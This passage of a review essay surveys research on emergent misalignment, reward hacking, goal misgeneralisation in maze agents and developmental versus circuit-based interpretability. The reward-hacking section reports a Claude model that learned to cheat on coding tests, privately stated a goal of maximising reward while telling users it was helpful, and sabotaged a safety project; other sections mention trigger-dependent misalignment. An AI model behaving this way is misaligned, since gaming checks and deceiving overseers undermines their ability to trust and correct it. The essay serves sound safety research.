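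This can't be the whole explanation, though. Lion with the penalty still caused far more misalignment than Muon, and SGD contradicted the pattern. Its adapters were the most concentrated, yet its models were better aligned than the others, and the penalty made them worse. The SGD models also had much higher losses, so they had learned less of the harmful data. That may explain why they were better aligned, but it doesn't obviously explain the effect of the penalty. Brown and colleagues suggest that momentum could be involved, since SGD was the only optimiser they tested without momentum or something similar. They also suggest that a low-rank change might be necessary for emergent misalignment, which seems premature while the SGD results remain unexplained.

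### Whether larger models are more vulnerable

Brown and colleagues also found no effect of model size above a billion weights. Schreiber and Goldstein had found a strong one.

| | Schreiber and Goldstein | Brown and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models compared | 13, including GPT-4o | 12 |
| Largest model | 671 billion weights | 235 billion weights |
| Measure | difference in average score from a model trained on good data | rate of misaligned answers |
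| Result | correlation of 0.67 for code and 0.90 for medical advice | no trend above 1 billion weights |

The choice of models could explain a good deal. Schreiber and Goldstein's correlation for code depends on a few models of around 200 billion weights or more, and they acknowledge the two largest effects could be driving it. The model with the largest effect, DeepSeek-V3.1, is nearly three times as large as any model Brown's group tested. The effects of size and model family are also hard to separate when so few models are that large.

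The training data may matter too. Evans suggests that insecure code affects stronger models more because a model sees the code as malicious only if it notices the flaw and realises that the user doesn't know about it. Bad medical advice is more obviously bad. In line with this, Betley and colleagues report that misalignment from insecure code is nearly absent in models weaker than GPT-4o but occurs in about 50% of answers from the newer GPT-4.1. In Nadaf's 14-billion-parameter model, insecure code produced misaligned answers no more often than the educational version did. Li and colleagues measured a weakening effect from code format, which could also make a small model's misalignment too weak for a significance test to detect.

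But this can't explain why Schreiber and Goldstein's correlation was even higher for medical advice. In that case, small models also became misaligned, but less severely than large ones, so a severity scale could show a trend where a count of misaligned answers shows none. But when Schreiber and Goldstein switched to counting badly misaligned completions to insecure code, the correlation with size got slightly stronger, so the choice of measure is probably not a sufficient explanation either. Brown and colleagues concede that their result might be an artefact of the standard way of measuring misalignment.

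Differences in training are another possible explanation. Schreiber and Goldstein set each model's learning rate by a rule based on its size, and did not compare models at equal loss. If larger models fitted the harmful data more closely, they would look more vulnerable for that reason alone. Training the same models on the same data to the same loss with one optimiser, then applying both measures, would help settle the question.

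### Looking for an abrupt turn

In 2025 Edward Turner and colleagues reported a phase transition during fine-tuning on harmful advice. They trained a rank-1 adapter and found that its weights abruptly changed direction at about the time the model became misaligned. If this change reliably accompanied misalignment, a developer could watch for it instead of questioning the model at every checkpoint.

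Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, explain how to measure the turn. Let $v_t$ be the adapter's weights at step $t$, and compare the directions from there to the weights five steps later and five steps earlier:

$$c_t = \cos\big(v_{t+5} - v_t,\; v_{t-5} - v_t\big)$$

If the weights move in a straight line, the two directions are opposite and $c_t = -1$. A right-angled turn gives 0, and a complete reversal gives 1.

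Rao and colleagues fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. They also tried the opposite order. In the first phase, the weights turned sharply at about step 200, but the turn did not match a change in misalignment. In the later phases, the weights turned repeatedly, whether the model was becoming more or less misaligned.

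That makes the turn a poor warning sign, though the experiment is weaker evidence against a transition than it may seem. It used one model and mainly one dataset, and the researchers tested behaviour less often than they measured the weights. In the comparison they cite, the turn came from the rank-1 adapter and the misalignment rates came from a run with rank-32 adapters, so the two runs may not have changed at the same step.

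Differences in answer length can also make such experiments misleading, as the researchers found. At first, about 40 examples of safe advice seemed to cure their model, which then resisted further training on risky advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and once the researchers matched the lengths, they could misalign the model again. They conclude that emergent misalignment is brittle and depends on superficial features of the data. However, the length difference mainly affected the cure, and they had no trouble producing the misalignment itself.

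The transition didn't occur when Soligo and Turner trained a steering vector instead of an adapter, and they suspect it is an artefact of learning several components at once. A rank-1 adapter is a product $b\,a^\top$, so how fast each part learns depends on the size of the other. The same kind of dependence produced a plateau and a sudden rise in the simple model of induction heads. A steering vector has only one part, so it lacks this dependence. If they are right, the abruptness comes from the form of the adapter, and a developer could learn little from it about when a model becomes harmful.

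Behaviour can still change quickly. In one of Schreiber and Goldstein's DeepSeek runs, alignment hardly changed until step 8 and then fell sharply. But counting only answers below a fixed alignment score can exaggerate a jump, as all-or-nothing scoring did for arithmetic. On the finer measure Betley's group used, the probability of misaligned answers rose steadily after about step 40. The group notes a resemblance to grokking, but a delay before misalignment appears does not alone show that the same process is involved.

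Nadaf's first-step measure can't identify a harmful dataset, but it does predict some of where misalignment will grow later in training. For each test question, Nadaf calculated how far the first training step would shift the model towards a misaligned answer, then measured the actual shift during training. The correlation was between 0.77 and 0.80, and the relationship was much the same at step 20 as at step 375. This suggests that the model moves gradually in a direction that was there from the start. However, the measure mostly predicts which questions are easier to shift, whatever the training data.

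### When models learn to cheat

In all these experiments, someone chose harmful data on purpose. Misalignment can also develop during reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks, receives a score for each attempt, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. If the scoring has a loophole, the model may learn to exploit it instead of doing the task, which is called reward hacking. For example, the model might write a program that passes its tests by printing the expected answers without calculating anything.

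In 2025 MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic trained a Claude model in a close copy of the company's usual reinforcement learning for coding, with loopholes in some of the tasks. As Evans describes the study, the model learned to cheat and, as it did, became misaligned in ways unrelated to coding. When asked about its goals, it sometimes wrote in its private reasoning that its real goal was to maximize reward, then told the user that its goal was to be helpful and harmless. When given real work on a safety research project, it tried to sabotage the project.

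Mia Taylor and colleagues found in 2025 that fine-tuning on examples of harmless cheating can also produce misalignment. When misalignment rises alongside cheating, the cheating itself is therefore a likely cause, though something else in the training could be responsible. Schreiber and Goldstein report that the effect was weak or absent in two of the smaller models Taylor's team tested. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a 2026 survey, warns that such misbehaviour can survive later safety training.

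According to Evans, Anthropic trains some internal models to answer every request, including dangerous ones, to measure what they can do. Some of these models turned out to be somewhat malicious themselves, which Anthropic had not intended. Evans thinks that training a model to help with all kinds of harm probably gives it a somewhat bad disposition in general.

Early stopping would be harder to use here. In Schreiber and Goldstein's experiments, the skill to keep was writing insecure code, and most models learned it before they became broadly misaligned. A company training a coding model wants it to code well without cheating. If misalignment grows along with the cheating, the company has to either close the loopholes or stop training before the model finds them, which may be long before it codes well. A different optimiser might help, but Brown and colleagues have tested theirs only on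 fixed sets of examples and leave reinforcement learning to future work.

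## Maze agents: predicting goals from training history

Reinforcement learning can produce an unwanted goal even when the agent is rewarded only for doing what the researchers want. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent, drawn as a mouse, to find a piece of cheese in a maze. The mouse earned a reward only for reaching the cheese, but during training the cheese was always in the top right corner. When the researchers put it somewhere else, the mouse ignored it and went to the corner.

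They call this goal misgeneralisation. The agent remains capable in a new setting but acts as though it had a different goal from the one its designers rewarded. An agent that got lost or ran into walls would only be showing a failure of capability. Their formal definition requires low reward in the new setting and, on average,

$$p_{\text{agent}}(x) > p_{\text{device}}(x)$$

where $x$ is the path the agent takes. The left side is the path's probability if the agent is pursuing some reward or other, and the right side is its probability under a policy (a rule for choosing actions) that isn't aimed at anything.

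For an agent to competently pursue the wrong goal, its training must be varied enough to teach it a real skill. There must also be a proxy, such as the corner, that coincides with the intended goal in training but not afterwards. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn proxies that are simpler than the intended goal or that bring more frequent reward.

More varied training helps much more in some environments than in others. In CoinRun, a video game in which the coin is normally at the far right, placing it randomly in 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that spreading the coins over the last fifth of the level was enough for an agent to collect them anywhere. In the maze, however, the mouse kept using location as a guide until the cheese could appear in quite a large region.

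### Channels that track the cheese

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, examined the inner workings of one of Langosco's networks, which has 3.5 million weights. During its training, the cheese was always somewhere in the top right five-by-five block of squares.

This is a convolutional network, which slides small filters over an image. Each filter produces a channel, a grid of numbers that shows where in the image some pattern occurs. About halfway through, the network has 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 grid. The researchers looked through these channels and found 11 that were active at the position of the cheese.

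They tested these channels by replacing their activity with activity from other mazes. At the point where the mouse had to choose between cheese and corner, its most likely move changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place. So the channels affect behaviour mainly, but not entirely, through the position of the cheese.

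The researchers could also redirect the mouse. Setting a single activation in one channel to 5.5 often sent the mouse to the matching part of the maze, even though there was no cheese there. This worked best for targets near the usual route to the top right. In small mazes, the typical probability of each move towards the target was 0.65 when they edited one channel and 0.70 when they edited all eleven. Moving the cheese itself worked better still, so other parts of the network must also track the cheese's location.

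In a second kind of edit, Mini and colleagues used the difference between the network's activity with and without cheese. Subtracting this difference made the mouse much less likely to head for the cheese, but adding it had no effect. A similar edit for the top right corner worked when the difference was added but not when it was subtracted, and the eleven channels don't explain this asymmetry.

The best predictions came from a simple statistical formula rather than from the channels. The group fitted it to three distances in each maze, such as the distance from the cheese to the corner. It predicted with 82.4% accuracy whether the mouse would reach the cheese, compared with 71.4% for always guessing that it would. The mouse was more likely to reach the cheese when the straight-line distance to it was short, even after the researchers allowed for the length of the path, so how close the cheese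 looks seems to matter. The formula is useful for predicting what the mouse will do in a new maze, but fitting it required thousands of observations of the trained agent.

In *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) report a similar result in language models. They found a small set of attention heads that encode a model's next sub-goal in a coding task. When they transplanted this encoding into a task in another programming language, the model wrote the same operation in different tokens.

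Neither analysis explains how training produced the goal. A mouse that always went to the cheese would presumably also need channels that track the cheese, so finding such channels doesn't explain why this mouse also learned to go to the corner.

### Why the corner can come first

*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* offers a developmental explanation. Its experiment used an open grid, simplified from an environment in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), with the top left as the usual corner for the cheese. When the cheese was always in that corner, the mouse learned only to go there. When the cheese was placed randomly in 60% of episodes, training typically went through three stages.

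| Stage | What the mouse does | Average LLC |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | moves up or left at random | 28 |
| 2 | heads for the corner, taking the cheese if it is on the way | 126 |
| 3 | goes straight to the cheese | 329 |

At each transition, regret (the shortfall from the best possible reward) fell sharply and the estimated LLC rose. This fits singular learning theory's trade-off between accuracy and complexity, with regret in place of loss.

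A developer who stopped training at the second stage would get a mouse that heads for the corner. If the cheese never leaves the corner, the second and third policies earn the same reward, so nothing in training favors the third. The researchers predicted the general pattern of falling regret and rising complexity, but they identified the stages by watching agents train. The theory's link to gradient descent is also still a conjecture.

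### Training on one goal, then another

Predicting an agent's goal from its training history requires many agents with different histories. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 298 agents. Each had to reach an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross, in small mazes that changed every episode. Some agents trained on one goal and others on two in sequence. In at least one stage of training, 190 of the agents also encountered a distractor, an object that brought no reward.

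The researchers then tested every agent in mazes with two objects from a set of 24, some of which were green or had shapes that had never served as goals. Each agent had 100 attempts at each of the 276 possible pairs. Training on a single goal doesn't determine how an agent should choose between a green ring and a blue diamond, so its choices could have been erratic.

They weren't. Brown and Young gave each object a single score for each agent, with the probability of choosing A over B depending only on the difference:

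$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(V_A - V_B)}}$$

A difference of 1, for example, means the agent chooses A 73% of the time. They fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs and predicted which object the agent would reach more often in each remaining pair. Excluding near-ties, the predictions were right 89.73% of the time. An agent therefore rarely prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and 24 scores summarise the 276 comparisons fairly well.

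The scores also varied regularly with training. Some features were more salient than others, meaning they had more influence on what the agent later pursued. Shape usually mattered more than colour. Crosses were the most salient feature and black, the colour of the maze walls, was the least. An agent trained on red crosses strongly preferred other crosses to other red objects, while one trained on red diamonds preferred other red objects to other diamonds.

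Early goals persisted through later training. An agent trained on blue diamonds and then on red crosses still favoured blue objects and diamonds at the end. If the two goals shared a feature, training on the second strengthened the shared feature, and the new feature gained less. For instance, after training on red crosses, an agent that already pursued red diamonds valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on red crosses. Reversing the order of two goals that shared a feature could therefore change the agent's final preferences considerably, but order made little difference when the goals had nothing in common.

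### Latent policy gradients

Brown and Young predict these preferences with a method called latent policy gradients. It replaces the agent's 4.8 million weights with ten latent variables, one for each colour and shape, which account for behaviour but aren't observed directly. It then simulates how training would change these variables.

First, a matrix $S$ turns the latent variables $w$ into a value for each feature. An object's value is the sum of the values of its colour and shape:

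$$V = \phi \cdot S w$$

where $\phi$ has a 1 for each feature the object has and a 0 for the others. The choice rule is much like the one above, with an extra option for reaching neither object:

$$P(A) = \frac{e^{V_A}}{1 + e^{V_A} + e^{V_B}}$$

For each stage of training, the method then adjusts $w$ by gradient ascent, which is gradient descent with the direction reversed, to increase

$$J = p + \tau\, h(p)$$

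Here $p$ is the probability of reaching the training goal. The entropy $h(p)$ is largest when $p$ is one half, so the second term stops $p$ from reaching 1. Each stage starts from the final $w$ of the previous one.

All the agents share the same 57 numbers, which are the 55 entries of $S$, the constant $\tau$ and a starting value for $w$. The researchers fitted these numbers so that the simulated preferences would match the observed ones. Predicting a new agent's preferences then requires only a description of its training.

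With no distractor, the simulation settles when the goal's value reaches $1/\tau$. In the fitted model $\tau$ is 0.698, so this target is 1.43, which means an 81% chance of reaching the goal. The value of each feature $i$ changes by

$$\Delta V_i = \left(\frac{1}{\tau} - V_{\text{goal}}\right)\frac{k_i}{k_{\text{goal}}}$$

where $k_i$ measures how strongly training on this goal affects feature $i$, and $k_{\text{goal}}$ is the sum of $k_i$ over the goal's two features. Each $k_i$ comes from the matrix $SS^\top$, which describes how far training on one feature carries over to another.

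Suppose an agent trains on a red diamond and then a red cross, with every value starting at zero for simplicity. For the red diamond, the fitted $k$ is 4.87 for red, 3.85 for diamond and −1.21 for cross. Training on the red diamond therefore raises the value of red to $1.43 \times 4.87/8.72 = 0.80$ and diamond to 0.63, and lowers cross to −0.20.

The red cross now has a value of $0.80 - 0.20 = 0.60$ before any training on it, so the second stage has to add only 0.83. For this goal, $k$ is 4.10 for red and 8.47 for cross, so red gains 0.27 and cross gains 0.56. The table compares the result with other training histories.

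| Training | Red | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| red diamond only | 0.80 | 0.63 | −0.20 |
| red cross only | 0.47 | −0.05 | 0.97 |
| red diamond, then red cross | 1.07 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| red cross, then red diamond | 1.03 | 0.40 | 0.82 |

As the third row shows, the new feature, cross, gains little because red already supplies much of the required value. Training on red crosses in the second stage also hardly changes diamond, so the early goal persists.

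The agents in the last two rows trained on the same two goals in opposite orders, which leads to opposite predictions for a maze with a blue diamond and a blue cross. The agent that trained on the red diamond first should reach the diamond in 42% of episodes and the cross in 33%. The agent that trained on the red diamond second should reach the diamond in 31% and the cross in 47%.

### Predicting new training histories

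Brown and Young compared the full method with simpler versions. The table gives the average KL divergence between the predicted and observed choices, so lower is better. For the first column, they fitted the model to three quarters of the agents and predicted the choices of the rest. For the other columns, they fitted it to agents with a simpler kind of training and predicted the choices of agents with a more complicated kind.

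| Version | Held-out agents | From one stage to two | From no distractors to distractors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.153 | 0.185 | 0.154 |
| Ignores the order of stages | 0.155 | 0.202 | 0.158 |
| Adds pairs of features, no carry-over between features | 0.164 | 0.201 | 0.165 |
| No carry-over between features | 0.179 | 0.207 | 0.176 |
| Uses only the last stage | 0.207 | 0.264 | 0.190 |
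| Equal chance for every outcome | 0.368 | 0.378 | 0.366 |

The results in the middle column are the most impressive, because the model had never seen an agent with a second stage. Ignoring everything before the last stage made predictions much worse, so the history matters. Its order matters less, since the version that ignores order did almost as well on held-out agents, though Brown and Young concede that their model may not fully capture the order effects they observed.

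The full method also identified the preferred object 87.7% of the time, but this was measured on the same agents the researchers had used to fit it. Accuracy fell to 79.0% when they considered only the relative preference between the two objects and left out the chance of reaching neither. The version that uses only the last stage scored 77.3% and 71.7% on the same two measures.

Fitting a separate value to each feature for each agent, using the agent's actual choices, gives a loss of 0.125, the lowest a model of this kind can reach. The full method's loss on the same data was 0.151, so it achieved about 89% of the possible improvement over equal chances. It computed each agent's values without using that agent's choices.

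Some of the remaining error may be due to chance. In another of Langosco's mazes, an agent trained to reach a yellow line usually chose a yellow gem over a red line. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) trained over 1,000 agents in a simplified version of that maze, changing only the random seed. When offered a green line or a yellow gem, some agents preferred the line and others the gem. A screen makes yellow from red and green light, so an agent can learn to find a yellow line through either colour, and the seed seems to determine which. In a later batch of 512 agents, only one was highly capable and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line.

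A model that predicts from training history alone must make the same prediction for all agents with the same history. Brown and Young used only one seed for each history. They argue that having many similar histories partly makes up for this. That is reasonable for average effects, but similar histories can't show how much two agents with the same history would differ.

### Conditioning and other simple laws

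The method closely resembles a 1972 model of how animals learn to associate cues with food or a shock. In the Rescorla–Wagner model, named after the psychologists Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner, each cue that is present changes in strength by

$$\Delta V_i = \alpha_i \beta\,\Big(\lambda - \sum_j V_j\Big)$$

where $\alpha_i$ is the cue's salience, $\beta$ is a learning rate, $\lambda$ is the most the outcome can support, and the sum covers all the cues present. An animal that has already learned that a light predicts a shock will learn little about a tone that later accompanies the light, because the light leaves almost no shortfall. Psychologists call this blocking. In the maze, red partly blocks cross in the same way. When two cues start together, the more salient one takes most of the strength, as cross does when an agent trains on red crosses alone. This is overshadowing.

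Without carry-over between features, and with no distractors, training to convergence on a goal also gives the same final values in both models, with $1/\tau$ in place of $\lambda$, and only the speed differs. Brown and Young's main addition is the carry-over, which the table suggests improves predictions noticeably.

Both models also add up the values of separate features, so neither can describe an agent that pursues red crosses but not other red things or other crosses. Some psychologists prefer configural theories, in which animals learn about whole combinations of cues. The version with pairs of features, which tested a similar idea, did worse than the full method but better than the other version without carry-over, so combinations may matter. A model with both feature pairs and carry-over might do better than a model with only one of them.

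Latent policy gradients, like the equation for finger movements, summarise a complicated system with a few quantities and a law for how they change. But the finger equation needs only one variable, and it predicted slower recovery and early switches, which experimenters then looked for. Latent policy gradients have ten variables and 57 fitted numbers, and so far they have mostly predicted new cases of effects that Brown and Young had already seen. The law in latent policy gradients also describes how the quantities change during training, not while the trained agent is running.

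Nobody knows whether the ten variables correspond to anything inside the agents, so the objection that prediction is not explanation applies here too. It should be easier to answer than in the fingers example, because researchers could look inside the network for a representation of the value of red, as Mini's group did for the cheese. They could then check whether that value rises and falls over training as the simulation predicts.

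### Developmental Cognitive Interpretability

The maze experiment is the first worked example of a broader research agenda, Developmental Cognitive Interpretability. The agenda aims to describe AI systems in terms of goals, beliefs and motives, model how these change over training, and so predict behaviour that developers can't safely test. A model that behaves well in tests may share its developers' aims, or it may only be doing what earns approval. The two could look the same until the model meets a situation where they lead to different actions.

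The agenda rests on four assumptions, each more specific than the last:

1. Out-of-distribution behaviour has some structure.
2. A few interpretable latent variables can capture that structure.
3. Information about training is enough to predict how those variables change.
4. What researchers learn from similar systems will carry over to new kinds of training and new situations.

The maze agents support all four, although the support for the fourth is narrow. Brown and Young predicted goals from new training histories of at most two stages, using one architecture, one learning algorithm and one kind of maze.

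There is some evidence for the first two assumptions in language models. Score models like the one for maze objects also seem to fit language models' choices, and persona directions may be latent variables of the right kind. However, some models become misaligned only when a trigger is present, which shows how conditional their behaviour can be. According to the agenda, nobody has directly demonstrated the third or fourth assumption in language models, and the main uncertainty is whether the approach will scale to them. The plan is to start with simple training that gives a model a particular character, then see how its choices between values change.

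No test of latent policy gradients on a language model seems to have been published as of early December 2026. Results on related questions are mixed. *Where Do LLM Values Come From?* tried to predict how a model's values change from the data used after pretraining and describes its results as "somewhat inconclusive", perhaps because its approximations were too simple. More encouragingly, *may research note*, part of an effort to map language models' values, trained a model to follow individual prohibitions and reports that one can predict how this training generalises to other prohibitions, with results that correlate across models.

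*PoEM* (Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba, 2026) predicts the outcome of reinforcement learning on a new reward by combining models already trained on other rewards. If the new reward is a weighted sum of the old ones, the best policy can be built from a weighted combination of the existing policies' log-probabilities. This could save a developer a training run. But the mouse in Langosco's maze had a correct reward and still learned to go to the corner. When several policies earn the reward, a developer would also need to know which one training will produce.

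## Arguments over whether the two kinds of explanation compete

Both kinds of explanation apply to the mouse that runs to the corner of its maze. Its channels show how it keeps track of the cheese, and its training suggests why it learned to head for the corner. These explanations fit together easily, but researchers disagree about how much either kind is worth without the other, and some of their arguments, if correct, would make one kind unnecessary.

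Naomi Saphra, who studies how language models change during training, is a prominent critic of research that looks only at finished models. In The Gradient's *Interpretability Creationism*, she recalls that Europeans once thought a cuckoo's egg honoured the bird whose nest it was in. Without knowing how cuckoos evolved, they could hardly have seen that the cuckoo was exploiting the other bird. Saphra thinks researchers are similarly tempted to invent a purpose for a pattern inside a finished network, when it may be a leftover from early training, much as the human tailbone is a leftover from evolution. She makes the stronger claim that "nothing makes sense in AI except in the light of stochastic gradient descent" in Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves* (2025).

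Her detailed position is milder than that. In the essay she accepts that some claims need no training history, such as the claim that a certain neuron responds to a certain property. She also says that watching training can't establish causes without experiments. She asks researchers to repeat their analysis on several checkpoints.

Biderman and colleagues, who include Saphra, want a science that can predict and control training. Jesse Hoogland's group, which used the LLC to divide training into stages, calls its programme developmental interpretability. Barez and colleagues describe this programme as mainly aiming to explain how structures form, with forecasting as a secondary aim. They don't treat the study of training as a rival to the study of circuits, since a theory of why a circuit forms would belong to both.

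### How and why

In 1961 the biologist Ernst Mayr distinguished proximate from ultimate causes. Scientific American's *The New Meanings of How and Why in Biology?* explains the distinction with his example of bird migration. Proximate causes concern how a bird's brain orients and navigates, and ultimate causes concern how migration evolved. Mayr thought the two kinds of cause answered different questions and so were not alternatives. In 1963 Niko Tinbergen, who studied animal behaviour, separated four questions: what mechanism produces a behaviour, how it develops during the animal's life, what it is for, and how it evolved.

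Applied to neural networks, the argument goes like this:

1. A circuit explanation says how a trained model produces a behaviour.
2. A developmental explanation says why training produced a model that behaves this way.
3. Two explanations conflict only if they give incompatible answers to the same question.
4. So circuit and developmental explanations can't conflict.

The first premise is the weak point because people who study circuits often claim more than how a model works. Someone who concludes that an image classifier needs its neurons that respond only to cats is answering Tinbergen's question about what a trait is for. Evidence from training has contradicted that answer for such selective neurons, though it is still true that they respond to cats.

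Biologists have objected to Mayr's division on other grounds. Laland, Odling-Smee and colleagues, in *More on how and why*, still find it useful, but think it led many people to assume that an organism's development has no bearing on evolution. *The Proximate–Ultimate Distinction and Evolutionary Developmental biology*, in The Philosophers' Magazine, discusses their objection that causes can run in both directions, as when peahens' preferences and peacocks' tails each affect how the other evolves.

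At every training step, the gradient depends on what the network currently computes, so the circuit at one step helps determine the weights at the next. This is why Singh and colleagues had to know the parts of the induction circuit before they could explain its sudden appearance. A circuit explanation of a half-trained network is part of the developmental explanation of the finished one, so the two kinds of explanation can be compatible without being independent.

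### Identical weights, different histories

Imagine two models with exactly the same weights, one trained on harmless data and the other on harmful data. They will behave identically on every input. In symbols,

$$P(y \mid x, \theta, H) = P(y \mid x, \theta)$$

where $y$ is the output, $x$ the input, $\theta$ the weights and $H$ the training history. Philosophers say that the weights screen off the history. In the same way, someone who already knows the air pressure learns nothing more about the coming storm from a barometer.

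This becomes an argument against developmental explanations if we add the premise that a factor that makes no further difference to a behaviour isn't needed to explain it. Training history would then add nothing to the explanation once researchers understand the weights.

The equation is true of any model that has stopped training. If training resumes, two models with the same weights could develop differently, because optimisers such as Adam also use a running record of earlier gradients, and the models' records may differ. The added premise is also reasonable if the only question is how the model behaves, but it would not help a developer who wants to know why a model became harmful.

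This argument depends on the condition "once researchers understand the weights", which may not be met. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) point out that researchers can read every weight and alter any activation exactly, and still don't understand the system. *Training Process Transparency through Gradient Interpretability* raises the possibility that dangerous behaviour in a finished model could stay hidden even from a full analysis of its internals, in which case researchers would have to catch it as it formed. Actual investigators may therefore still need the training history, even if an ideal investigator could ignore it.

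An experiment from July 2026 suggests that the two kinds of explanation do compete. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) studied model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a quirk so that researchers can test whether interpretability tools find it. They used three harmless quirks: belief in false facts about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines whenever the subject was military. They trained 61 models in seven ways, adjusting the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. They also trained "students", which learned a quirk only from the answers of one of these models. Each student started from a different base model than its teacher.

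One of the tools was an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's internal activity. The oracle received activity only from prompts unrelated to the quirk. Another language model then tried to identify the quirk from the oracle's answers.

| How the model acquired its quirk | Quirk correctly identified |
|---|---|
| Direct training, average of all methods | 41.1% |
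| From a teacher, average of all students | 16.3% |
| From a teacher trained on example conversations | 28.9% |
| From a teacher trained on documents about the quirk | 21.7% |
| From a teacher trained on pairs of better and worse answers | 5.6% |

None of this contradicts the equation, because the models have different weights. But models that behaved similarly differed greatly in how easily they could be inspected, depending on how they were trained. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that direct training often uses unnatural text, which leaves its own traces, while a student is exposed to the quirk only through ordinary answers. The tools also generally worked best when they could compare a model with its version from before the quirk training, so even successful readings of the weights relied partly on knowledge of the model's history.

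These models had only about a billion weights, and small differences in behaviour remained. The training history was also a rough guide at best, since the method that made one quirk easiest to find often didn't work that way for another quirk, or for the same quirk in a different base model. Changing the order of the training data hardly mattered, though the researchers tested this only for the cake facts.

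Biderman and colleagues also argue for studying training because an account of a training process applies to every model the process produces. In the bracket experiment, extra "almost nested" strings made every new model learn to count. Anyone who knows this can make a good guess about the next such model before it has any weights to inspect. A circuit found in one model can support the same kind of forecast only if the next model has it too.

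### Which level of description lasts

Different attention heads can carry out the same algorithm at different checkpoints. According to the argument from stability, an explanation of how a model does something should survive changes that do not affect what it does, so it should describe the algorithm and leave out the heads. If this is right, some apparent conflicts between circuits and training histories are only about the level of description. For example, if head 7 now performs a step that head 3 performed earlier in training, this contradicts the claim that the model uses head 3, but not the description of the algorithm.

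The main evidence comes from Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*. They studied models with 70 million to 2.8 billion weights at 154 checkpoints as the models trained on 300 billion tokens. At each checkpoint, they searched for circuits, in this case the smallest set of connections that kept at least 80% of the model's performance on a task. One of the four tasks was to continue "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Another was to complete "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year.

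Four types of head mattered for these two tasks, and they appeared at similar times in models of very different sizes.

| Type of head | What it does | When it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Induction | continues a repeated pattern | soon after 2 billion tokens |
| Successor | follows "Thursday" with "Friday" | at about the same time |
| Name mover | copies the correct name to the output | 2–8 billion tokens |
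| Copy suppression | makes an already likely repeated word less likely | over a similar period, at varying speeds |

Later in training, some heads partly or completely stopped doing their job, while the model performed as well as before. The successor heads weakened in this way, perhaps because fewer of them were handling more of the task. Tigges and colleagues found that individual heads in the circuit for the John and Mary task changed but the algorithm stayed the same. The size of a circuit could also fluctuate considerably without the algorithm changing.

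Biderman and colleagues conclude that a claim about one numbered neuron is at the wrong level, and that a scientific theory should describe mechanisms at a level that doesn't vary from one training run to another. They acknowledge that this is difficult because the algorithm sometimes varies too. Networks trained on modular addition can learn either the "clock" or the "pizza" algorithm, and models trained on bracket sequences can learn different rules even when they differ only in their starting weights.

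The algorithm behind an ability can also change within a single training run while the ability persists. According to Barez and colleagues, some induction heads turn into function vector heads, which come to dominate learning from a few examples. The four tasks in the 2024 study may have been unusually favourable, because the researchers chose simple ones that earlier work had analysed. They hope others will test more complex circuits.

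Even heads of the same type don't always contribute in the same way. In the circuit that earlier researchers found for the John and Mary task, copy suppression heads made the model worse by lowering the probability of the correct name. But in the models Tigges's group studied, they helped by lowering the probability of the wrong name.

Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, doubt that there is one correct level of explanation, because mechanisms contain other mechanisms. A biologist can treat a neuron's firing as one step in a larger process or explain the firing itself in terms of ion channels, and neither account is more real than the other. Which level matters depends on what the researcher wants to do.

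That seems right, and it weakens the argument from stability. An engineer who wants to edit one particular model needs to know which heads produce the behavior in that checkpoint, even if they do so only briefly. But to make a claim about the next checkpoint or the next model, the engineer needs a description that has been shown to last, and only a comparison across training can show that.

### When several explanations fit

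Researchers usually accept a circuit if it reproduces the model's behaviour when they replace the activity in the rest of the model. But more than one circuit can pass this test. Singh's small transformers worked almost perfectly with only their strongest induction head, and also with only the other seven. A researcher who tested either set first could have reported it as the circuit. Passing the test doesn't show that a circuit is the only explanation, or the complete one.

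Interpretability methods can also find structure that training did not create. Biderman and colleagues note that sparse autoencoders give plausible interpretations of networks with random weights. So do saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that most affect the output. Some of what these methods find must therefore come from the data, the method or the researcher's imagination.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi set a stricter standard, under which a researcher's explanation should match the network's activity at each step as well as its output. They hold that a trained network contains an ideal explanation of its own behaviour, made up of the steps it computes. By this standard, neither of the smaller circuits in Singh's transformers would fully explain the full model, because all eight heads are active in it.

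Williams and colleagues reject a "One True Decomposition". Their examples include feature splitting, where changing a sparse autoencoder's settings produces more or fewer features, some finer than others, with no principled way to choose between them. The disagreement may be smaller than it looks, because a coarse feature for birds and a fine one for robins can both be accurate. Ayonrinde and Jaburi themselves say the best explanation depends on how much precision the researcher needs.

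Developmental explanations have the same problem. In *Behaviour Is an Incomplete Measure of Reasoning Development*, Lam-Muir (2026) trained a transformer with 30 million weights to follow chains of relations in an invented world, such as the employer of someone's sister's neighbour. The model moved on to longer chains once it answered over 95% of new questions correctly. When the questions looked like English sentences, the model took 13,055 epochs to learn chains of three relations, then only eight to learn chains of four.

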